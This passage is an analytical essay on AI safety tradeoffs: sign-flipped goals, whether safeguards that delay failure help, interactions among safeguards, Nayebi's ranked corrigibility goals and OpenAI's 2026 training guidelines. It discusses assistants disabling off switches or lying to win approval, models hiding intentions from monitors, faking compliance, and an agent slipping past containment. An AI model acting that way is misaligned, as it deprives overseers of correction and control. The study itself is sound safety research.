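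If an AI contains an exact description V of what people value, a small error could make it maximise −V, which is the worst outcome by human standards. The same error in an AI that maximises paperclips would only make it avoid paperclips. An AI that cares about V is also vulnerable to blackmail, because anyone who wants to threaten it can use V to work out the most effective threat, and might carry it out.

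Designers could try to limit the harm from a reversed goal by adding a decoy. They could tell the AI that the worst possible event, worse than any human suffering, is the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper. If its goal were reversed, the AI would cover the universe in such pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that the only reason anyone might produce the code is that its goals mention it, so it would remove the decoy when building its successor. A better decoy would be an event that already happens occasionally, weighted just enough that the AI spends a little effort preventing it.

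His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI could do limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators haven't approved. It would then not need a full description of human values, or any description of what people consider worse than death. If people label examples for it, they can give death and everything worse the same label.

The same idea would have helped at OpenAI. Suppose that, in the invented figures, the starting model also wrote gloomy text a fifth of the time, and the labellers gave gloomy and explicit text the same low score. The reversed training would have boosted both by the same factor, so gloomy text would have remained 200 times as common as explicit text. The drawback is that a correctly trained model would no longer have learned to avoid explicit text more strongly than gloomy text.

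Yudkowsky doesn't apply this advice to every disaster. An AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 is close to one that gives −34, so designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. But he thinks few simple goals would lead to outcomes worse than extinction, so designers can stay well away from such outcomes, and most errors would not produce them.

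### How likely and how bad a near miss is

Brian Tomasik develops the argument in an essay on near misses, published on the website Reducing Suffering. In his first example, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values but minimises them instead of maximising them. In his second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or other illnesses. He expects far less suffering per mind in the second case, because the AI isn't aiming for it.

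An attempt at alignment is worse than building an AI with no concern for people only if the terrible near misses outweigh the successes. Let success be worth 1 and an indifferent AI 0. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability s, produces something like SignFlip with probability p, and otherwise does no better or worse than indifference. If SignFlip is k times as bad as success is good, the attempt is worth

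s − pk

If s is 10 percent and k is 1,000, the attempt is worse than indifference when p is above 1 in 10,000. If k is 1, it is worse only when SignFlip is more likely than success. Much of the argument therefore depends on how we weigh extreme suffering against extreme happiness.

Tomasik makes a similar calculation for someone who wants only to reduce suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that removed all of it would reduce suffering by one millionth of the maximum, while a reversed AI would add almost the whole maximum. Giving the AI this goal would then do net harm in expectation if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Someone who wants more of something rare, such as paperclips, has much more to gain than to lose, because a reversed AI could destroy only the few paperclips that would have existed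 anyway.

The one-in-a-million threshold equals the assumed level of default suffering, as a fraction of the maximum. If the future would otherwise contain 1 percent of the maximum, the chance of a reversal would have to exceed 1 percent. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that risks of astronomical suffering are comparable in severity and probability to extinction, and that superintelligent AI could help prevent them as well as cause them. If they are right, an AI that cares about suffering could prevent more of it than Tomasik's figure assumes. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and draws no overall conclusion from it.

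Reversals also happen outside computing. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's technical staff about an email that claimed to come from Google. One of them meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Tomasik points out that a correct reply or a string of nonsense would have been harmless.

For a powerful AI, he suggests error-correcting memory, simple checks, and having independent teams specify the goal. In the OpenAI accident, a sign error survived a whole training run, but people noticed it when they read the output. A complete reversal should be one of the easier faults to catch, unless the system is capable enough to hide it. A subtly wrong idea of happiness would be harder to detect, but would also lead to less suffering per mind. If the worst near misses are usually the easiest to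 notice, p and k will rarely both be large, though this is an inference and isn't very reassuring if k is in the millions.

The value of 0 may understate the harm an indifferent AI would cause. Tomasik notes that it might simulate people or animals in agony if this helped with some calculation, whereas the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) adds that an AI devoted to creating happiness could be about as reckless as one devoted to paperclips, because it might accept a great deal of accidental suffering to create more happiness sooner. An AI that works as intended could also cause suffering if its builders wanted to punish their enemies.

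The safest goal depends on which error occurs. In SignFlip, an AI told to value happiness and ignore suffering would do the least harm, since its reversed goal would only remove happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, the safest goal would be to care only about preventing suffering, because an AI with that goal would have no reason to create all those minds.

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, where a government raises no revenue at a tax rate of 0 or 100 percent. There are no near misses if nobody does alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and none if the research succeeds completely. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it before the peak and lowers it afterwards. Nobody knows where the peak is. The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doesn't think it's obvious that near misses are worse overall than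 indifferent AI. He recommends more work on avoiding near misses, including the kind of separation that Yudkowsky describes, rather than less alignment research.

### Safeguards that only delay a failure

Safeguards could also make things worse by postponing an AI's failure until it is more powerful, even if there is no error in its values. *AI Safety*, by Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, makes this argument with the example of a climber whose chalk only means that she falls from higher up.

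The general argument has four premises:

- a safety failure will occur
- the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be
- safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure
- we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse

A failure here means, roughly, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The objection doesn't apply to all precautions. Sterilising a surgical instrument, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous.

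Suppose an AI gains one unit of power each year, and its first failure does damage equal to its power that year. It has a 50 percent chance of failing each year without safeguards and a 10 percent chance with them. The danger might end after some years because the AI stops gaining power or because people learn to make it safe. The table counts only the first failure.

| Danger ends after | Chance of failure without safeguards | Chance of failure with safeguards | Expected damage without safeguards | Expected damage with safeguards |
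|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 97% | 41% | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| 7 years | 99% | 52% | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 65% | 1.99 | 3.03 |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 2 | 10 |

The safeguards multiply the expected damage by five if the danger never ends, but reduce it if the danger ends within seven years. Failure doesn't have to be certain for the safeguards to do harm. If the danger lasts ten years, they increase the expected damage even though they prevent failure entirely about a third of the time.

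Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a different reason to think that safety work leads to more powerful systems. He argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, power in the example would grow faster as well as for longer.

### Replies to the climbing argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. *Optimism* denies that failure is certain. They answer that safety would then have to improve faster than danger grows. They think this is unlikely because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and because safety requires precision while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if an AI's ability to protect people usually matches its ability to harm them, they argue, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse will do more harm the later it comes.

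These reasons to expect trouble don't make it certain. In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve a plateau in AI's development. A plateau would end the danger in the same way as the time limits in the table. In a reply to critics, they still press the challenge that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

*Mitigation* means reducing the damage from a failure that is assumed to be coming, like putting a net below the climber. The three philosophers do not object to measures such as antiviral drugs for someone whom an AI is about to infect. But they argue that mitigation often changes when failures happen, and that spreading out the timing does harm even if the average time stays the same. Suppose the AI's power equals the number of the year, and damage is the square of its power. A failure that always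 comes in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she fell, so they might be worth having even if she climbed higher as a result.

*Holism* is the view that we should consider all the consequences, not just the first failure. In one version, the benefits of AI may outweigh its eventual failure. If the danger never ends, safeguards in the example give people an average of nine safe years instead of one, but add eight units of damage. They are worthwhile if each safe year is worth more than one unit. But if damage is the square of power, each safe year must be worth more than 23 units. The philosophers call this a gamble, since AI's long-term effects could as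 easily be horrible as wonderful.

Another version of the argument is that a larger first failure teaches people more. They reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, those measures make each later climb worse too. They admit having no decisive answer to the view that a bad enough first failure would end all climbing.

They illustrate the most damaging objection themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, since that is now the attack on the town, but obviously we should still save the village. They answer that with AI, the later disasters may not be inevitable, and an early one might lead people to prevent the next. Saving people along the way might also bring the final disaster forward, if AI that seems safe attracts more funding.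 They agree that such cases are complicated.

This concession is more important than the philosophers suggest. In the table, AI development stops after the first failure. If developers repair the system and carry on, the expected damage in any year is the chance of failure multiplied by the AI's power that year. Cutting the chance from 50 to 10 percent then reduces the total by four-fifths, whether or not the danger ever ends. The argument against safeguards therefore depends on early failures stopping AI development, or at least slowing it a great deal, and a company might choose to continue. The argument also gives no reason to oppose measures that stop AI development directly, and the philosophers mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among its possible consequences.

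### Partial alignment and imperfect layers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at least as pessimistic about powerful AI, but they don't conclude that partial safety is worse than none. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they answer "No" to the question of whether alignment is all-or-nothing. They think a careful designer could in principle build an AI that turns out well despite some errors, but that this would require far more understanding than anyone now has. An AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time today might still destroy humanity once it became powerful enough.

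They also expect little from trial and error. Researchers can learn a lot from weak systems, but an AI powerful enough to put humanity past the point of no return would differ from those systems in many important ways. They say this worry doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

We would need another premise to conclude from this that partial alignment is worse than none. For example, partial success might persuade people to build a powerful AI that they otherwise wouldn't have built. We would then be comparing partial alignment with having no powerful AI, which is the option Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

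Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables and presents no theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about evidence, but if the problem appears only in systems too powerful to test safely, both sides will struggle to get decisive evidence. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions a related form of all-or-nothing thinking, arguing that preventing existential catastrophe shouldn't be the only priority because actions can greatly improve the long-term future in other ways.

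The alternative to perfect alignment is to combine several imperfect safeguards. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 debate, reports that the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thinks approximate safety through layered defences might be enough. Suppose there are five layers, each of which misses a fifth of dangerous actions. If the layers fail independently, only 1 in 3,125 dangerous actions gets past all five. But if 5 percent of dangerous actions can defeat every layer, perhaps because the AI has learned how all of them work, at least 5 percent will get through however many layers there are. In effect, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that this shared weakness will be large in powerful systems.

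Unlike chalk, one layer of protection can fail without causing a disaster. If a monitor misses an attempted sabotage and a restriction on the AI's access then blocks it, the developers find out that the monitor is faulty before anyone is hurt. In the climbing argument, people learn from falls. With several layers, developers can also learn from failures that were caught, provided that they investigate each one instead of treating the block as proof that the system is safe.

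How likely this learning must be to succeed depends on what an early failure would do. Suppose, in the earlier example, that five years of work might end the danger, and that if it doesn't, nothing ever will. If the first failure would stop AI development, safeguards reduce the expected damage only if the work has at least a 93 percent chance of success. If damage can't rise above its year-five level, the required chance falls to 77 percent. If developers would carry on after each failure anyway, safeguards reduce the expected damage even if the work has no chance of success.

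## Yes-or-no safety conditions and the order in which they are met

A layer of protection, like a ban on a shortcut, is often either in place or not. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof does not cover such conditions, because it uses the rate at which welfare changes as each quantity rises slightly, and a ban has no slight increases. The second-best pattern can still occur, but to find it we have to compare whole sets of conditions.

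### Comparing sets of conditions

Let v(S) be the true value of the outcome when developers meet only the conditions in the set S. Two conditions, A and B, give four values: v(none), v(A), v(B) and v(AB). Meeting only A is worse than meeting neither condition if v(A) is below v(none).

A is worth v(AB) − v(B) when B is in place and v(A) − v(none) when it isn't. The difference between the two is the interaction, which we calculated earlier for the two bans:

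I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

If A helps once B is met but does harm alone, I must be positive. The reverse isn't true, because two conditions can be worth more together and still be harmless apart. Rearranging the formula gives an exact test:

v(A) − v(none) = [v(AB) − v(B)] − I

So A does harm alone only when the interaction is larger than the gain from A with B in place.

In the three-strategy example, the interaction between the two bans is 15, meaning that each ban changes true value by 15 more when the other is already in place. Banning the crude shortcut raises true value by 7 if the subtle one is already banned, so on its own it changes true value by 7 − 15 = −8. Banning the subtle shortcut raises true value by 15 if the crude one is already banned, so on its own it changes nothing.

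The test also agrees with the example of accurate and clear explanations if designers can only set each quantity to 0 or 1. The interaction is then −2c, and full clarity adds 1 when the explanations are accurate. Clarity alone does harm if −2c is more than 1, which means c is below −0.5, the same threshold as before.

Many safeguards interact in the opposite way. Suppose a system attempts 100 dangerous actions, each of which does 1 unit of harm if it succeeds, and a monitor and a sandbox each stop 80 percent independently. The value is −100 with neither safeguard, −20 with either one alone and −4 with both. Each safeguard therefore adds 80 alone but only 16 when the other is present, so the interaction is −64. When two safeguards overlap like this, and each still helps when the other is present, neither can do harm alone, so the worse-than-none pattern requires safeguards that depend on each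 other.

### Which safeguard to add first

If the designers ban the subtle shortcut first, true value stays at −2, then rises to +5 when they ban the crude one. If they ban the crude shortcut first, true value falls to −10 before rising to +5. The ban on the subtle shortcut is therefore the safe one to impose first, although it appears to achieve nothing by itself.

In practice, designers may well ban the crude shortcut first, because they can see the system using it. They may not learn about the subtle one until that ban has pushed the system towards it.

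Sometimes neither order is safe. If true value is 0 with no safeguards, −1 with either one alone and 5 with both, the designers have to either introduce both at once or add them one at a time while the system is switched off or confined to a test environment. In the second case, the system isn't running where it can cause harm while it has only one safeguard.

### What removing one safeguard at a time can't show

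Researchers often study what each part of a system contributes by removing one part at a time from the finished version, a method called ablation. Six yes-or-no safeguards can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Ablation tests seven of these combinations, the full set and the six sets with one safeguard missing. All seven include at least five safeguards, so researchers can't learn from them what any safeguard does alone.

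Two invented systems show how much this can hide. Each can do honest work, which has a true value of +5, or take one of six shortcuts, whose true values run from −1 for the first to −6 for the sixth. Each system picks the permitted option with the highest proxy score, and honest work always scores lowest. Less harmful shortcuts score higher in the first system and lower in the second.

| Bans in force | Milder shortcuts score higher | More harmful shortcuts score higher |
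|---|---|---|
| All six | +5 | +5 |
| All but the ban on shortcut 1 | −1 | −1 |
| All but the ban on shortcut 6 | −6 | −6 |
| None | −1 | −6 |
| Only the ban on shortcut 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Only the ban on shortcut 6 | −1 | −5 |

In the first system, 31 of the 64 combinations of bans are worse than no bans at all, while in the second system none are. The two systems still give the same results on all seven tests, because removing any single ban leads either system to the shortcut that ban covered. Based on these results, every ban appears valuable.

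Removing safeguards in pairs would reveal the difference, but it takes another 15 tests and measures each interaction only with the other four safeguards in place. Developers who are adding safeguards one by one would do better to use seven tests to check each stage of the planned order, from none to all six. In the first system, they could ban shortcut 6 first and work down to shortcut 1, and true value would never fall. Ablation is still the right way to test what happens if one safeguard fails after all six are running.

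### Safety goals in order of priority

Designers can also build a ranking of goals into the system itself, so that it never gives up a more important goal for a less important one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes this for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

The simplest version is a one-round game. An AI assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch. It can also propose the action and wait for a human to approve it, or switch itself off. Neither side can see everything about the situation. The assistant has five goals, in this order:

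| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and lower otherwise |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 if prospects for a set of other goals don't change, and as low as −1 if they do |
| Task | How useful the result is, from −B to B |

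The fourth goal adapts the attainable-utility penalty to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.

Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. But the assistant actually maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅. The sum behaves like a strict ranking because every score is bounded and the weights are far enough apart:

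- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/m) × α₅

Here m is the size of the smallest nonzero impact an option can have. Each goal must also have a smaller weight than the one before it. Nayebi proves that under these conditions, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep impact to a minimum. The assistant pursues the task only after meeting these goals.

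The gaps between the weights can be small. If B is 1 and m is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. But if some option has an impact of only 0.1, the assistant loses 0.5 by choosing it and could gain up to 2 in task score, so it may choose that option. The fourth weight would then have to be more than 20. If impacts can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough, and the sum is no longer a strict ranking.

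With ordinary weights, the protection can disappear. Suppose all five weights are 1, the task is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 0. If the assistant expects a refusal, it gains 10 by acting immediately and loses at most 4 on the safety goals, so it disables the switch.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across a class of environments where shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum. The proposed weighted sum is also a single number, but the result seems not to apply to it because it rewards deference directly and heavily, rather than because it has five parts.

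### Errors and longer horizons

In practice, developers would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error, and the constant shrinks as the gaps widen. With the weights above, a perfect planner, and scores that are each wrong by up to 0.001, that chance is at most 37 percent. Weights of 40, 21, 20, 10 and 1 reduce the limit to 15 percent. The real chance could be far lower in both cases, but small errors can greatly weaken the guarantee.

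The extension to many rounds only covers agents that value later rounds very little. It uses a discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values each round compared with the one before. The proof requires each goal's safety margin to be larger than anything later rounds could add or take away. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and the weights must add up to more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ must be below 0.1. Developers usually choose a value close to 1. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards when γ is high, but that would also limit what the safety goals can be worth in any one round.

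A different argument may work better. An assistant that waits, tells the truth and has no impact already gets the highest safety scores in every round, so a violation could raise only its task score. If γ is 0.99, B is 1 and m is 0.5, a low-impact weight more than 400 times the task weight would outweigh any such gain. This assumes that a safe option is always available and that the scores are exact. Nayebi leaves automatic adjustment of the gaps, including for γ near 1, to future work.

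### When a goal or the overseer is missing

Nayebi's theorems don't cover a version with one of the goals removed, but the proofs suggest what would happen. In the one-round game, the goal of preserving the switch has no effect, because the deference goal already makes the assistant wait, and waiting never disables the switch. Removing the switch-preservation goal in an ablation test would therefore change nothing, even though that goal might be all that protected the switch if the deference goal failed.

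Truthfulness is different because no other goal replaces it. Without it, an assistant could wait for approval as required but lie to get it. If the task score wrongly favoured a harmful action, the approval requirement would then do little to prevent that action. The result would be no worse than if the assistant had acted without waiting for approval, unless people had trusted it with more because it always asked.

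The proposal also depends on how the human overseer uses the off switch. Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible assistant can still do harm, using an example in which the action is bad and the overseer approves everything. The assistant benefits people on average if shutdown isn't harmful on average and the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they shut the assistant down whenever its action looks worse than a shutdown.

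If deference and vigilance count as two conditions, meeting only one of them can be worse than meeting neither. The paper doesn't discuss this case. Suppose the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant's task score for the action may be the correct −2 or a mistaken +1.

| Conditions met | Task score accurate | Task score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2 |
| Vigilance only | 0 | −2 |
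| Deference only | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the score is accurate, an assistant that cares only about its task switches itself off. A deferential one proposes the action anyway, because its first goal penalises switching off as much as acting without permission, and the careless overseer approves it. If the score is wrong, deference alone makes no difference. The interaction is 2 in both columns, but adding deference when the overseer is already vigilant gains nothing in the first column, where the score is accurate, and 2 in the second, where it is wrong.

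This is a weak argument against deference, since designers want deference because they don't trust the task score. It is a better argument for checking that overseers sometimes refuse.

### Two conditions that are harmless apart

Two safety conditions can depend on each other completely even when meeting only one does no harm. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition between AI lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. Each copy in a lineage either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or spends everything on replicating itself. In each training cycle, a shared failure hits the whole lineage with probability p, after which the copies need restoring.

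Helping people puts a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times, but it can help the lineage recover from losses. If humans prefer to restore the copies that helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies recovers better and grows faster in the long run. This works only if humans accurately target the helpful copies and the lineage is not too good at restoring itself.

Let s be the probability that humans restore a helpful copy, with 1 − s the probability for a selfish one. Let h be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by the human capacity to restore it. If humans offer no other reward, natural selection favours some helpful behaviour only when s is above

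[(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

When p is 0.02, c is 0.1 and h is 0, the threshold is about 0.855, so humans who direct restoration correctly 80 percent of the time would get no helpful behaviour. If h rises to 0.2, the threshold is 0.997, and if h rises slightly further, even perfect targeting fails.

The same model gives the share of copies that selection makes helpful:

| | Cannot restore itself (h = 0) | Restores itself well (h = 0.5) |
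|---|---|---|
| Accurate targeting (s = 0.95) | 14.6% | 0% |
| Poor targeting (s = 0.6) | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy and self-restoration both vary by degree, but the thresholds make them behave almost like yes-or-no conditions. Meeting either one adds 14.6 percentage points if the other is already met and nothing otherwise, so the interaction is also 14.6 points. Lo and Zhao prove that neither better targeting nor greater dependence on humans ever lowers the helpful share. Meeting one condition first is therefore safe by this measure, though it may waste effort.

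The share of helpful copies can differ from true value. Selection may favour some helpful behaviour, but too little for humans to survive. But AI systems' dependence on humans can protect people even when it produces little help, because a shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems, which weakens the AI population harming people.

Human control leaves less room for error in the model. When people can't evaluate AI systems perfectly, penalties for selfish behaviour produce real compliance only within a certain range of strength. Weak penalties don't deter selfish behaviour, and very strong ones give AI systems more to gain from faking compliance or evading control. Raising a penalty beyond that range without improving the evaluation can therefore reduce real compliance, which fits the claim that more can be worse.

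### Whether a short list could be enough

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, hopes that people can find a limited, understandable set of conditions that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely if an AI system met them all. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" refers to what is required or forbidden, rather than what is best.) Similarly, we can protect someone's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, even if we know nothing about music. If the hypothesis is right, designers would face far fewer combinations than if safety required every human value.

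More precisely, the hypothesis concerns a model of the world and the finite courses events could take in it. Each condition gives such a course a score of zero or less. Under the hypothesis, people can be reasonably confident of survival if every score is near zero, and it is feasible to get them all near zero. Dalrymple suggests that the conditions could forbid an AI from crossing certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Such rules might prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but they would probably not let the AI cure cancer, which happens inside the body.

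The hypothesis is weaker than a claim to have captured human values. He wants to prevent catastrophe, and perhaps carry out a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, while people look for a better solution. Relying on the same conditions for decades could be risky.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it covers only v for the full set. With ten conditions, v would still be unknown for the other 1,023 combinations. A rule against crossing bodily boundaries might be useless, or possibly harmful, if the AI could still manipulate people into hurting each other. A short list does make the problem easier to manage, because designers can examine more of the combinations and may be able to wait until every condition is in place.

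The restriction to finite courses of events also matters for checking the conditions. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible. Checking a limited number of steps can be practical, so developers could repeat the check at intervals instead of trying to certify a system permanently.

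### Judging the safeguards together

One way to avoid running a system with a dangerous combination of safeguards is to make developers justify the whole set first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers making a safety case have to explain why their safeguards are enough in combination, whereas a checklist could give them credit for each safeguard separately.

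On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models that move in this direction. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning and have three parts:

- alignment training, which includes cleaning the training data and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment
- containment, which includes having models attack the company's own sandboxes to find gaps
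- monitoring, which includes alerts that can pause a run automatically and records that agents cannot alter

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were then a goal and not a requirement. By November, it had introduced them as a new process (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). At each stage, from research to internal use to public release, it now asks whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for what the model can do and has access to. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls after release, so a combination that is sufficient at one stage may not be at the next.

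Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the three parts as reinforcing safeguards. They mostly resemble the monitor and the sandbox in the earlier example, where each covers for the others' failures and is useful alone. But they could work against each other in at least one way. If training penalises bad intentions that a model writes down in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out, which gives monitors less evidence. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which strong pressure of this kind led models to conceal misbehaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI's guidelines accordingly advise against letting automated graders see the model's reasoning. A review of the training alone could miss this problem, because the penalty would appear to work.

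Forbidding any training until every safeguard is in place has the further advantage that developers can build the safeguards in any order, since no model is trained with only some of them. OpenAI applied something like a veto when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority.

The rule works only if developers know when a condition isn't met. In the same month, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the company's containment had been weaker than it believed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that meeting them all would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants OpenAI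 to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.
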